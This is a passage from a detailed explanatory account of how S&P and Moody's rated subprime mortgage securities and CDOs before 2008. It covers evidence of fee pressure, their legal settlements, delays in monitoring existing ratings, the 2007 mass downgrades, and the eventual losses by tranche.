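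If fees influenced ratings, the biggest customers should have had the most influence. He, Qian and Strahan found in a 2009 working paper that large issuers of mortgage securities received more generous ratings, especially in 2004–2006. They could not see the loans behind each deal or its full structure, so the ratings may have differed because large issuers sold different products. Their published 2012 version relies on prices instead. During the boom, investors demanded higher yields on large issuers' bonds than on small issuers' bonds with the same rating, and the large issuers' bonds later lost more of their value. Investors seem to have suspected that an AAA rating meant less when the issuer was one of the agency's biggest customers. Their suspicion doesn't prove that fees influenced ratings, but it counts against the view that everyone believed the ratings.

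### The case for honest error

The agencies told Congress that they, like nearly everyone else, had been wrong about housing. Michael Kanef, who ran Moody's structured finance group, testified in 2007 that Moody's had raised its loss expectations and protection levels on subprime pools by about 30% between 2003 and 2006, and had repeatedly warned investors about weaker lending. S&P's president testified in 2009 that its assumptions had allowed for some decline in the housing market, but not for one so steep. Part of this defense is supported by the evidence, since the agencies did get stricter until the end of 2004, and risky loans performed tolerably until house prices stopped rising.

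The economists Foote, Gerardi and Willen made the most forceful case for shared optimism in their 2012 paper *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* They pointed out that the firms closest to the mortgage business lost the most, and that some of the biggest winners were outsiders who bet against it. If insiders had knowingly sold bad securities to outsiders, as the popular account holds, they should have done better than the outsiders. Like the bank analysts described earlier, investors knew roughly what a fall in house prices would do but did not expect one.

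By October 2008, write-downs on CDOs of this kind had reached $34.1 billion at Citigroup, $33.2 billion at AIG and $26.1 billion at Merrill Lynch, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz. Merrill was the agencies' largest CDO customer and had the most power to press for generous ratings, yet it lost heavily on the resulting bonds.

These losses are weaker evidence about the agencies, which held few of the bonds they rated. More importantly, the agencies could have been both optimistic and biased, and sincere optimism may have made it easier for fees to influence ratings. An analyst who expects house prices to keep rising will think that a few points of missing protection can do no harm, and so will concede them to keep a client. The same belief would lead the client to accept the bonds without worrying.

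Most of the statistical findings fit either a stale model or a wish to keep clients. Either would have produced the fall in risk-adjusted subordination and the inaccurate ratings of low-documentation deals. Shared optimism does not explain three findings about CDOs: two departments of one agency made different assumptions about the same CDO, an agency used a looser standard than the one it published, and it departed further from its model when a competitor was more lenient. The case that fees distorted ratings is weaker for ordinary RMBS, which accounted for far more of the AAA bonds, and there it rests more on timing and emails.

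### What the agencies admitted

The Justice Department sued S&P in 2013. S&P settled before trial in February 2015, agreeing to pay $1.375 billion to the department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It signed a statement of facts acknowledging that its executives had based decisions about testing and releasing updates to its CDO model at least partly on how the updates would affect business with issuers. Throughout that period, S&P had promised investors that its business with issuers did not affect its ratings. S&P did not admit breaking the law, and the settlement contained no finding that it had. It also withdrew its claim that the government had sued in retaliation for its 2011 downgrade of US government debt.

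The admission confirms that commercial concerns affected S&P's methods. It does not show how much any particular rating would have changed if S&P had released the updates on time, or that the analysts who used the old model thought its results were false.

In January 2017, Moody's agreed to pay almost $864 million to settle with the Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia, again without admitting liability. It acknowledged that it had rated some Aaa structured securities using a more lenient standard than the one it had published, and had not announced this to the market generally. Moody's also agreed to keep its commercial staff separate from the analysts who assign ratings.

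## Waiting for defaults: why new loans look safe

Once a deal had closed, the borrowers' payments began to show whether the rating was right. But an agency that had been too lenient took years to find out, because new loans rarely default, the market kept adding new loans, and rising house prices let many struggling borrowers repay.

People who have just taken out a mortgage can usually make the first payments. Illness, divorce and layoffs take time, and savings run out slowly, so the risk of default starts low and rises for two or three years. It then falls as the weakest borrowers leave the pool and the rest build up equity. This ageing is called seasoning, and a graph of the default rate against the age of the loan is called a seasoning curve.

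The Bond Market Association's *Uniform Practices/Standard Formulas* (1999), a manual from the bond dealers' trade group, sets out a standard default curve for ordinary mortgages. The annual default rate climbs from zero to 0.60% over the first 30 months, stays there until month 60, and falls to 0.03% by month 120. In one of the manual's examples, 2.78% of a pool eventually defaults, but only about 0.13% of the pool defaults in the first year, roughly a twentieth of all the defaults.

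An analyst with one year of data would have to multiply the defaults by about 20 to project lifetime defaults, and a small error in the curve would produce a large error in the projection. The Bond Market Association did not intend its curve for home equity loans, a label the market often used for subprime mortgages too. Analysts had to estimate a subprime curve from the few years of loans they had.

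Losses on the bonds came later still. A pool records a loss when the lender sells the house, and the manual's sample calculations put that sale 12 months after the default. Excess spread covers the first losses, so a BBB tranche could keep paying in full long after enough borrowers had defaulted to eventually wipe it out.

### Growth keeps the average loan young

Suppose 2% of loans have defaulted after one year, 6% after two and 12% after three. If lenders make the same number of loans every year, a pool of one-, two- and three-year-old loans has a default rate of (2 + 6 + 12) / 3 = 6.7%. If the number of new loans doubles every year, the pool has four one-year-old loans and two two-year-old loans for every three-year-old loan. Its default rate is then (4 × 2 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 12) / 7 = 4.6%, even though loans of each age default at the same rate as before.

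Growth can also hide loans that are getting worse. Start with the first pool, and suppose that lending begins to double every year while each year's loans default 40% more often than the previous year's:

| | Start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of the newest loans, compared with the start | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Default rate of the whole pool | 6.7% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 8.9% |

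After two years the newest loans are twice as risky as the old ones, but the pool still looks slightly better than it did at the start. An analyst could also mistake slower growth in lending for a decline in loan quality. If lending stops doubling and levels off, the default rate climbs from 4.6% to 5.6% and then 6.7%, even if the loans stay exactly as good as before.

Based on the totals given earlier, subprime lending grew by about a third a year between 2001 and 2005. At that rate, the example pool shows 5.7% instead of 6.7%, so growth alone made the market look somewhat safer than it was but could not have hidden most of the problem.

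### Bad loans that ended in repayment

Rising house prices hid more. During the boom, struggling borrowers could often sell or refinance, and their loans then counted as repaid.

Many subprime loans practically required early repayment. The most common type had a fixed interest rate for two or three years, then a market rate plus about 6 percentage points. Most also carried a penalty for early repayment, which usually expired just as the rate changed. The economist Gary Gorton argued that lenders designed the loans this way so that borrowers would have to refinance, and the lender could decide again whether to keep lending to them. Bhardwaj and Sengupta (2008), in *Did Prepayments Sustain the Subprime Market?*, found contract terms that fit this account. Borrowers repaid 77% of the two-year fixed-rate loans made in 2003 within three calendar years.

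Bhardwaj and Sengupta also tracked loans on which the borrower had fallen at least 30 days behind. These are their figures for people living in the mortgaged house, within two calendar years:

| Year of loan | Fell 30 days behind | Share of those later repaid | Share of those in foreclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 33% | 26% | 12% |
| 2003 | 27% | 35% | 11% |
| 2005 | 34% | 22% | 17% |
| 2006 | 46% | 9% | 27% |

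Borrowers repaid only 9% of the delinquent loans from 2006. If they had repaid delinquent loans from 2003 at the same rate, another 7% of all 2003 loans would have stayed in the pools as troubled loans.

Refinancing also reset the age of a household's loan to zero. A household that refinanced after 20 months left the pool just as its risk was approaching the peak, and entered a new pool as a new borrower. The new loan added to that year's lending, which kept the average loan young.

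Among fixed-rate loans from 2004, each extra percentage point of annual house-price growth raised the rate of repayment by 16% and cut the rate of default by 24%. Bhardwaj and Sengupta concluded that subprime lending collapsed because prices stopped rising and borrowers could no longer get out of their loans. They denied that lending standards within the subprime market had fallen.

### Six years of decline

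Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2011), in *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, reached a different conclusion about standards. They used records on about half of all American subprime mortgages made between 2001 and 2007. They counted a loan as delinquent if, within 12 months, the borrower was at least 60 days behind on payments or the lender had begun foreclosure.

They fitted a statistical model that related delinquency to the borrower's credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the level of documentation and other features of the loan. The model also included local unemployment and the change in local house prices since the loan was made. They then estimated what each year's delinquency rate would have been if all these factors had stayed at their average. The remaining differences between years measured changes in loan quality that the recorded factors could not explain.

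Suppose 5% of one year's loans become delinquent while house prices rise by 4%, and 4% of the next year's loans become delinquent while prices rise by 14%. If ten extra percentage points of price growth normally cut delinquency by two points, 6% of the second year's loans would have become delinquent under the first year's conditions. The second year's loans were therefore worse, despite their lower delinquency rate.

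On this measure, loan quality fell for six years in a row before the crisis. The unadjusted figures did not show the decline, because house prices rose so quickly between 2003 and 2005 that many struggling borrowers could still sell or refinance instead of defaulting.

Demyanyk and Van Hemert also found signs that the firms buying the loans partly understood the problem, since the extra interest charged on loans with high loan-to-value ratios grew over the period. But subprime rates fell relative to ordinary mortgage rates even as the loans got riskier, which is typical of a lending boom.

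Haughwout, Peach and Tracy (2008), in *Juvenile Delinquent Mortgages*, criticized an earlier draft for treating the initial loan-to-value ratio and later price changes as separate influences, although what matters to a borrower is how much equity is left. They also criticized it for assuming that a fall in prices raises defaults as much as an equal rise lowers them. In their own data, a 10% rise in local house prices lowered early defaults among owners living in their homes by 1.4 percentage points, but a 10% fall raised them by 4.8 points.

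The second criticism is serious for 2006 and 2007, because a model that understates the damage from falling prices will attribute some of that damage to bad lending. It matters much less for the earlier years, when prices were rising almost everywhere, so a decline in quality that began in 2001 needs another explanation.

The two studies also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Haughwout and colleagues found that early defaults on subprime loans from 2006 were 7.9 percentage points higher than on those from 2003. They attributed 2.5 points to the economy, chiefly house prices, and 0.9 to recorded changes in credit quality, but could not explain the other 4.5, even with hindsight. They took this as a reason to sympathize with surprised investors. Demyanyk and Van Hemert would count much of an unexplained rise like this as lower quality. The missing interviews and false statements described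 earlier could explain part of it, since neither would appear in the recorded data.

### How soon could anyone have known?

The simplest way to correct for the effects of age and growth is to compare loans made in different years, known as vintages, at the same age. Haughwout and colleagues found that the share of loans at least 90 days behind was as high for the 2005 vintage after 12 months as for the 2003 vintage after 20. The 2006 vintage had a higher share at 12 months than the 2003 vintage had at 30.

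It is hard to choose the age at which to compare vintages. Waiting two years gives a fuller record, but in the figures from Rajan and colleagues given earlier, the 2004 vintage still looked better than the 2001 vintage at that age. The 2005 vintage was the first that was clearly worse than all the others, and its two-year record was complete only at the end of 2007, months after the mass downgrades had begun.

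An early payment default, a serious default soon after the loan is made, gives a faster signal. Lenders often guaranteed loans to buyers for the first year, on the theory that careless lending would show up by then. Many of the early defaults came while borrowers were still paying their low introductory rate, so higher payments could not have caused them. This table gives the share of subprime loans on which borrowers fell at least 90 days behind within 12 months:

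| Year of loan | Early payment defaults | Full record available at the end of |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 6.7% | 2002 |
| 2002 | 4.7% | 2003 |
| 2003 | 3.4% | 2004 |
| 2004 | 4.7% | 2005 |
| 2005 | 6.6% | 2006 |
| 2006 | 11.3% | 2007 |

An agency that issued a warning at anything above 6% would have issued one over the 2001 loans and then no more until the end of 2006. The first warning would have looked like a false alarm, because the 2001 loans caused no crisis. The second would then have been easier to dismiss, because the 2005 loans were doing no worse than the 2001 loans had at the same age.

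But the 2001 alarm may have been justified, given the state of the loans. Within three calendar years, borrowers had paid off 44% of the delinquent owner-occupied loans from 2001, compared with 27% of those from 2005. Early defaults could show that many borrowers were in trouble, but whether those borrowers would still repay their loans depended on house prices.

An agency could instead have raised an alarm whenever early defaults were higher than the year before. This rule would have raised an alarm by the end of 2005, when the 2004 loans turned out worse than the 2003 loans, and none for the 2002 and 2003 vintages. But it would also be prone to false alarms, because if loan quality varied only at random, half of all vintages would be worse than the one before. Requiring two increases in a row would cut the false alarms to one in six vintages, but delay the first warning to the end of 2006.

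A three-month window gives an answer nine months sooner than a 12-month one, but it catches fewer defaults, so a handful of bad loans could trigger a warning. The data may also leave out the worst loans. *Securitization and Mortgage Default* (Elul, 2015) found that some subprime loans defaulted before anyone could put them into a security. An agency that looked only at finished pools would have missed these loans. To find them, it would have needed to ask lenders about every loan they had made.

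The best warning came from taking house prices into account. Demyanyk and Van Hemert repeated their analysis using only data available at the end of 2005 and still found a steady decline in loan quality. By then, the four vintages from 2001 to 2004 had a complete 12-month record. If quality had varied only at random, there would have been a 1 in 24 chance of those vintages running in order from best to worst. A mistake in the model was a greater danger than chance. An analyst who overestimated how much rising prices reduced defaults would have seen an apparent decline in quality whenever price growth sped up, even if lenders had changed nothing.

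A cruder check needed no estimate of that effect. House prices rose faster in 2004 than in 2003, which should have reduced defaults, but early defaults went up. The share of subprime loans with a second mortgage had doubled to 16%, which explained some of the increase but was also a reason to demand more protection.

An agency could also have looked at how subprime loans performed in states without a housing boom, such as Indiana, Michigan and Ohio, where the economy was weak. Among subprime borrowers there who lived in their homes and had borrowed 90–94% of the home's value, 10.2% defaulted early, compared with 5.4% in the boom states of Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada. Higher unemployment probably explains part of the gap, and the figures cover loans from 2001 to 2007, so an analyst in 2005 would have seen somewhat different ones.

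Comparing deals issued at the same time avoids much of the uncertainty about national house prices. An agency could already have seen the weakness that Ashcraft and colleagues found in risky and low-documentation deals by using performance data published before the crisis. The weakness appeared in every year's deals, so a warning based on it would have been fairly reliable. An agency could have used it to identify which deals it was rating too generously compared with others, but not to predict how far all of them might fall together.

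At the height of the boom, about 250 new deals were issued each quarter. An agency that waited until the end of 2006 for the 2005 vintage's full-year record, instead of acting on the evidence available at the end of 2005, would have seen roughly a thousand more deals come to market.

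## Monitoring outstanding ratings and the mass downgrades of 2007

Signs of trouble in young loans mattered only if someone at the agency was watching existing deals and could change their ratings. S&P and Moody's each had a surveillance department for this. The agencies' contracts required them to keep checking a rating for the life of the bond, and issuers paid them an annual fee to do it.

Monitoring began with a monthly report on each trust, which showed how much borrowers had repaid, how many loans were late and by how long, and how much the trust had lost on houses it had already sold. An analyst forecast losses from the late loans using roll rates, the assumed percentages of loans at each stage of lateness that will go on to default. The agency then compared the forecast with the protection each tranche had left, and an analyst looked more closely at tranches with little protection.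 Before a committee decided whether to change a rating, the agency could put it on a watchlist to warn investors that a downgrade was likely.

### One BBB- tranche after a year

Take the lowest BBB- tranche of the 2006 Goldman deal. It was worth about $7 million, and the slices below it could absorb $27.3 million of losses. The performance figures here are invented. Suppose that after a year borrowers have repaid a quarter of the pool, leaving $660 million, and that 13% of this is late:

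| Loans | Balance | Assumed to default | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 days late | $26 million | 15% | $3.9 million |
| 60–89 days late | $16 million | 35% | $5.6 million |
| 90 or more days late | $14 million | 65% | $9.1 million |
| In foreclosure | $22 million | 80% | $17.6 million |
| Repossessed but unsold | $8 million | 100% | $8.0 million |

Expected defaults come to $44.2 million. If the trust loses 40% of that, the late loans will cost it $17.7 million. Suppose about a year's excess spread covers another $14 million. The tranche then has $41.3 million of protection, 2.3 times the forecast loss, and seems safe.

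But borrowers are still up to date on the other $574 million, and in a pool this young most of the defaults are yet to come. If 12% of those loans default as well, the total loss rises to about $45 million and the tranche loses more than half its value. If the trust also loses 50% on each default instead of 40%, the total loss is nearly $57 million, which wipes out the tranche and causes losses in the one above. An analyst could use the same monthly report to justify keeping the BBB- rating or cutting it to deep junk, depending on what they assumed about borrowers who were still paying.

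The 50% figure was plausible. In a September 2006 email quoted in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, an S&P employee reported that the head of RMBS surveillance was seeing losses in the high 40s to low 50s, probably meaning the percentage lost on each defaulted loan. The employee wanted to publish the data but thought it might be "too much of a powder keg".

S&P also limited how its surveillance staff could act on a forecast of losses. A senior executive explained in July 2007 that the staff had been able to downgrade a bond only after actual losses, preferably by no more than three notches at a time, and could not downgrade higher-rated tranches that still passed their stress tests. In the example, a trust that had not yet sold its repossessed houses might have almost no losses to report. Once losses appeared, lowering a bond from BBB- to the CCC it deserved would take three separate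 downgrades.

### Too few people

In 2007 Moody's had 26 people monitoring more than 13,000 CDO securities, or about 500 each. At 1,800 working hours a year, that allowed about three and a half hours a year for each security. This slightly overstates the problem, because tranches of the same CDO share the same assets and an analyst can review them together. But those assets might include a hundred RMBS tranches, each backed by thousands of loans. Someone who read a draft of a Moody's article suggested removing the number of monitoring staff before publication, in case critics compared it with the number of securities.

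Ernestine Warner, who ran RMBS surveillance at S&P from 2001 to 2008, told Senate investigators that her resources had been adequate, but she had written otherwise at the time. In the spring of 2006 her group was responsible for a record 5,900 deals, and in June she reported a backlog of deals with out-of-date ratings. By December the data on nearly 1,000 deals were more than a month old, and she was asking to keep her team's temporary workers. In February 2007 she wrote that the group could not support its existing work, let alone a plan to downgrade weak deals earlier.

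In April 2007 S&P calculated that the monitoring group was seven people short. The group might have had enough staff if it hadn't had to cover deals from 2006, but those deals most needed monitoring.

Seven more people would not have cost much, about $1.4 million a year at a generous $200,000 each. *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011) puts the fee for rating a mortgage security at up to $135,000. At the top fee, about 11 deals would have paid for them, and S&P rated more than 1,600 RMBS deals in 2006. Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, testified that his firm had open positions but could not fill them as fast as the market grew. That may be true, but the agencies could also have taken on less new work.

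Instead, S&P had surveillance staff help with new ratings. Susan Barnes, who headed its RMBS ratings group from 2005 to 2007, said that almost half of them did so, for up to a quarter of their time. That would have taken at most about an eighth of the surveillance department's capacity, but the department was already behind. The way issuers paid for surveillance probably encouraged this, because a new rating brought in another fee, while the annual fee for an old one didn't depend on how carefully anyone checked it.

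Surveillance managers also had limited authority. Peter D'Erchia, who oversaw surveillance of all S&P's structured products, told the investigators that in late 2006 he had raised concerns about staffing and pressed for many more subprime downgrades, but that his superior disagreed. He blamed the dispute for his disappointing 2007 evaluation, and he lost the post in 2008 as part of wider job cuts. This is his account, but Warner also lost her managerial job.

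SEC examiners concluded in 2008 that the agencies had monitored existing ratings less rigorously than they had assigned new ones. All three agencies agreed to broad reforms.

### Better models, for new deals only

In July 2006 S&P changed its model to require about 40% more protection for the investment-grade tranches of subprime deals. Counting subordination alone, the BBB- tranche in the Goldman deal would have needed 4.3% of the pool below it, and it had 3.1%. (It is less clear what the change did for AAA bonds, since Ashcraft and colleagues found that average AAA subordination on new deals hardly moved that year.)

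S&P did not use the revised model to recheck the deals it had already rated. It announced in June 2006 that it would make no wholesale rating changes unless a deal's own performance got worse. Moody's, which had also tightened its assumptions, did much the same.

This created a deadline that sellers could try to beat. A CDO trader mentioned a theory that investors were wary of RMBS from June 2006 because banks had crammed bad loans into deals late that month to get them rated before S&P's revisions. It was only a theory about prices, but it shows that traders did not think AAA meant the same thing in June as in July. Arturo Cifuentes, a former Moody's executive, told the Senate hearing that applying a stricter model only to new deals creates two classes of security with the same grade.

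Both agencies told the investigators that a pool's actual performance predicted future losses better than a statistical model. This is a good argument for a five-year-old deal, because the data reflect things about the remaining loans that no model recorded at the start, but a poor one for a deal less than a year old, as many of these were. S&P could have retested only the deals from the previous year or two, which would also have taken much less work than retesting them all.

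Internally, S&P's managers gave different reasons. One wrote in October 2005 that the agency re-examined old deals only when their performance raised concerns, mainly because it lacked staff. It also lacked the cash-flow models for some types of asset, and managers worried about how much mass rating changes would disrupt the market. Several S&P managers and analysts later confirmed to the investigators that staffing and disruption were the real reasons. Similarly, in notes from March 2008, Moody's structured finance credit committee attributed its selective reviews to limited resources.

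The worry about disruption was partly reasonable. Rating agencies had long argued that investors want stable ratings, because a change can force them to trade or hold more capital, and a downgrade that is later reversed imposes that expense needlessly. This makes sense for a company that may recover from a bad year. It makes less sense for a thin mortgage tranche, whose holders seldom recover their losses. The argument also depends on investors preferring not to know when a rating was outdated, yet in December 2005 one prospective buyer withdrew from a deal after S&P confirmed that it was using the old method.

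S&P spent even longer arguing about its CDO model. It was ready to announce a new version, Evaluator 3, in the summer of 2005, but took more than a year to start using it, partly because it could not decide what to do about existing deals. In November 2005, a Morgan Stanley banker complained that his business was "on 'pause'" while he waited for an answer.

A draft S&P policy from May 2006 would have left a rating unchanged if the new model's result was within three notches of it, so a bond that the new model rated AA- could have stayed at AAA. If a tranche fell short by more than three notches because its assets had performed badly, S&P would have tested it again on the old model and kept the rating if it passed. It is unclear whether S&P ever ran this screening. In March 2007 a senior executive was still asking why the new criteria had not affected any outstanding deal, and what would happen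 if S&P applied them.

### From the first forecasts to the downgrades

On October 4, 2006, Moody's Economy.com, a forecasting business under the same parent company as the rating agency, forecast that house prices would fall in a report titled "Housing Market Downturn in Full Swing". The agency's own mortgage model assumed that prices would rise by an average of about 4% a year.

Two sizeable subprime lenders, Ownit and Sebring, failed in early December 2006, and by late February 2007, 22 had closed. Nearly 10% of subprime loans were delinquent by January, 68% more than a year before. In February, Warner relayed a colleague's view that the RMBS ratings would not hold through 2007.

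Investors were reaching the same conclusion, as the prices of the ABX indices showed. Launched in early 2006, these indices tracked the cost of insuring subprime RMBS against default. Each series covered 20 deals and had a separate index for each of several ratings from AAA down to BBB-. An index fell when insurance became more expensive. At a price of 70, for example, someone buying insurance on $100 of BBB- bonds would pay $30 up front plus a fixed annual premium. Sellers would want that much only if they expected heavy losses or needed a very large reward for the risk.

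The lower-rated ABX indices fell sharply in February 2007, but the mass downgrades did not begin until July. An agency could not have derived the right ratings from the indices, because their prices also moved with demand from traders who wanted to hedge or bet against housing. But a department that couldn't review every deal could still have used the fall to decide which to review first.

In April, Moody's projected that recent subprime loans would lose 6–8%. On the $881 million Goldman pool, that would be $53–70 million. With the protection assumed in the example above, a 6% loss would wipe out the lowest BBB- tranche, and an 8% loss would wipe out nearly all of the $30 million in the three BBB tranches. That month, a Moody's employee suggested a shared folder for bonds that looked likely to be downgraded soon.

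Both agencies kept rating new deals. In April they gave AAA ratings to three tranches of a CDO, Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1, although an S&P employee dealing with the bank that month had written that the bank's deals were unlikely to perform. Six months later most of Vertical's tranches were junk, and in 2008 the AAA bonds became worthless.

In the first week of July S&P issued more than 1,500 new RMBS ratings, almost as many as in an average month that spring. The investigators suspected that S&P was collecting fees while it still could. Some of the surge may have come from deals that closed at the end of the quarter, but the timing looks suspicious. On July 5 a UBS banker wrote that Moody's was meeting investment banks and trying to work out when to start downgrading and how much damage the downgrades would do.

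On July 10 S&P put 612 subprime RMBS tranches on watch, and it downgraded 498 of them two days later. Moody's downgraded 399 on July 10. S&P had already downgraded 739 RMBS that year and Moody's about 480, but those downgrades were spread over the first six months. Neither agency could give the investigators any meaningful record of how it had chosen the date for its July actions. When an investor asked about the timing on S&P's conference call, the agency handled the question so badly that one of its own executives compared the performance to the Nixon White House.

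The later downgrades reached much larger bonds:

| Date | Action | Original value |
|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2007 | S&P puts 612 subprime RMBS tranches on watch | $7.35 billion |
| July 10, 2007 | Moody's downgrades 399 subprime RMBS tranches and puts 32 on review | $5.2 billion |
| October 2007 | Moody's downgrades more than 270 CDO securities, as well as many Baa RMBS tranches | $10 billion (CDOs only) |
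| December 2007 | Moody's downgrades more CDOs and puts others on watch | $14 billion and $105 billion |
| January 30, 2008 | S&P downgrades or puts on watch 6,389 subprime RMBS and 1,953 CDO ratings | $270.1 billion and $263.9 billion |

The RMBS tranches on S&P's July list averaged $12 million, a typical size for the thin slices near the bottom of a deal. Those on its January list averaged $42 million because the problem was spreading to the senior bonds. Moody's began downgrading large numbers of Aaa tranches in mid-2008.

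Moody's still gave Aaa ratings to about 90% by value of the new RMBS it rated after July 2007. That share alone does not prove that its standards stayed the same, because few new subprime deals could find buyers and the mix of loans had changed. CDOs provide clearer evidence that they did. In August 2007 Eric Kolchinsky, a Moody's managing director, warned his superiors that deals from that spring were already on watch and that Moody's could not rate new ones in the same way. Yet that summer Moody's gave Aaa ratings to seven tranches of Delphinus, a $1.6 billion CDO, and S&P gave AAA ratings to six. All of these tranches were rated junk by the end of 2008.

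### Why so many ratings failed at once

Rating errors on corporate bonds usually come to light one at a time, as individual companies get into trouble. But the agencies had rated thousands of mortgage deals using much the same assumptions about house prices, so when prices fell, all of those deals were in trouble. Reviewing one 2006 subprime deal properly would have given an analyst good reason to doubt most of the others.

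CDO ratings depended on RMBS ratings, so errors in the RMBS ratings led to a second round of errors. A large downgrade of BBB bonds therefore undermined the CDOs that held them, even if those bonds had not missed a payment. In August, a UBS research note on 111 CDOs made from lower-rated tranches predicted an average loss of 1% on their senior AAA bonds, about 600 times Moody's five-year benchmark for Aaa, although UBS described its sample as skewed. The note circulated at Moody's, where an employee called it depressing, but Moody's did not start downgrading CDOs on a large scale until October.

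Because the agencies postponed reviews, ratings fell suddenly instead of gradually. If ten deals go bad every month, an agency that checks them promptly announces ten downgrades a month, and investors can adjust gradually. An agency that waits a year announces 120 at once. S&P let downgrades accumulate in roughly this way by waiting for actual losses. Both agencies also put off many downgrades that their own better models would have justified in 2006, because they did not retest old deals.

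Sudden mass downgrades do more harm when holders have to react, and rules tied to ratings could force some insurers, pension funds and banks to sell. Under the 2001 capital rule, a bank with $5 billion of AAA mortgage bonds needed $80 million of capital. If those bonds fell to BBB, it needed $400 million. A bank that could not raise the extra $320 million would have to sell $4 billion of the bonds, even if all of them were still paying in full. Other holders would be trying to sell similar bonds at the same time, and few investors could buy them.

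The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations seems to have overstated the role of the July downgrades when it called them the most immediate cause of the financial crisis. Lenders had been failing since December and the ABX had fallen in February, and the subcommittee itself wrote that soaring delinquencies and collapsing prices had forced the agencies to act. The July actions also covered only about $5–7 billion of bonds at each agency. Well-informed traders probably learned little about mortgages from the downgrades. But a downgrade could oblige an insurer to sell or a bank to find more capital, which a falling index did not.

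These rules also tempted the agencies to wait for better evidence, especially when a downgrade would do a lot of damage, and waiting made the eventual damage worse. S&P's managers had cited market disruption as a reason not to retest old deals in 2005, when there were far fewer bad ratings to correct. In October 2007 an S&P employee proposed that whenever the agency changed a model or its criteria, it should rerun every deal it had rated within 12 months of the change.

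## Judging the ratings by the final losses

A downgrade does not take money from a bondholder, so counting downgrades can make the ratings look worse than they were. Impairments are a better measure. Moody's counted a security as impaired once investors had received less than it promised or were almost certain to receive less.

The inquiry commission's staff found in 2010 that Moody's had downgraded about 80% of the 2006 RMBS tranches it first rated Aaa, but that just under 10% of them were impaired. Aaa CDO tranches from the same year went through the same housing market, but over 80% were impaired, more than eight times the rate for the RMBS tranches.

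Those counts treat a tranche that loses 1% of its principal the same as one that loses everything. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, measured the size of the losses, using data on almost the whole American market for RMBS without a government guarantee. They covered bonds issued up to 2008 and followed the payments to the end of 2013. By then, AAA bonds had lost 2.3% of their principal on average, and a small share of all the securities accounted for most of the losses. AAA bonds backed by subprime loans did better than other AAA bonds.

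A 2.3% loss is far smaller than most people expected during the crisis. In mid-2008, AAA RMBS from 2007 traded at about half their face value. The 2.3% is probably a little low for the bonds that matter most here, because the average includes older bonds that borrowers had largely repaid before the crash, and some bonds still had years to run in 2013.

### What the CDOs lost

Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, did the same job for CDOs. They identified 727 publicly traded CDOs built mainly from mortgage and other asset-backed securities, issued between 1999 and 2007 and worth $641 billion. They put the write-downs at $420 billion, or 65%. This table gives the average write-down by original rating, with every tranche counting equally. (Many CDOs split their AAA bonds into a senior and a junior slice.)

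| Year issued | Senior AAA | Junior AAA | AA | BBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 6% | 9% | 64% | 74% |
| 2003 | 16% | 44% | 61% | 64% |
| 2004 | 26% | 71% | 84% | 84% |
| 2005 | 44% | 83% | 94% | 93% |
| 2006 | 67% | 94% | 99% | 96% |
| 2007 | 76% | 93% | 98% | 98% |

By March 2011, 71% of the total write-downs had already happened. Cordell and colleagues estimated the rest by valuing the remaining assets at roughly what they would sell for, using steep discount rates. This probably overstates the losses of investors who kept the assets. Even if all $222 billion of those assets eventually paid in full, the CDOs would still have lost $296 billion, or 46%.

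Most of that money belonged to AAA investors. Bonds below AAA, including the unrated slices, came to only $106 billion. Even if those bonds lost everything, AAA holders must have lost at least $314 billion of the $420 billion, or 59% of their investment. On the most generous assumption about the remaining assets, AAA holders still lost at least 36%.

### Why AAA mortgage bonds outlasted AAA CDOs

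The two products had about the same subordination, averaging 23% for AAA subprime RMBS and 25% for the junior AAA tranches of CDOs built mostly from BBB bonds, according to Cordell and colleagues. But while the RMBS subordination absorbed mortgage losses directly, the CDO subordination had to absorb losses on BBB tranches, which modest mortgage losses could wipe out.

Imagine a CDO that holds only BBB tranches like those in the Goldman deal, which covered losses from 3.10% to 6.55% of the pool. The deals all suffer the same losses, and the CDO has a single AAA tranche with 25% subordination:

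| Mortgage losses after excess spread | Loss on the BBB tranches | Loss on the AAA CDO tranche | Loss on the AAA RMBS tranches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| 5% | 55% | 40% | 0% |
| 6% | 84% | 79% | 0% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 5% |

The CDO's AAA tranche goes from almost no loss to worthless as mortgage losses rise from 4% to 6.55%. The AAA RMBS tranches lose nothing until mortgage losses pass 20%, and then lose money slowly because they make up nearly four-fifths of the deal. In early 2007, forecasts of subprime losses mostly ranged from 3% to 5%. Cordell and colleagues calculate that losses had to reach only 1.5 to 2.5 times those forecasts to make CDOs of BBB bonds worthless, but 5 to 8 times to cause any loss on the AAA subprime RMBS.

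The BBB bonds could come under strain even without a fall in house prices. In April 2005 analysts at Lehman Brothers warned that new BBB subprime bonds risked a downgrade if house-price growth slowed to 5% a year. They thought the protection on these bonds suited price rises of 5–8% a year for the life of the deal.

The CDOs were also exposed to the same bonds many times over. A credit default swap, a contract that pays out if a bond fails, let a CDO take on a bond's risk without buying it. Cordell and colleagues found that 5,496 BBB subprime tranches appeared in these CDOs 36,901 times. The tranches were worth $64 billion, but the CDOs held $140 billion of exposure to them. Older CDOs were also at risk, because their managers could usually replace repaid assets for up to five years, so a CDO from 2004 could end up holding subprime bonds from 2006.

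Subordination also helps explain why AAA subprime bonds did better than other AAA mortgage bonds. Subordination averaged only 6% on AAA bonds backed by prime and Alt-A loans, about a quarter of the average for AAA subprime bonds. The agencies had asked for the least protection where the borrowers looked safest, but the nationwide fall in house prices hurt those borrowers too.

### Were the AAA ratings on RMBS roughly right?

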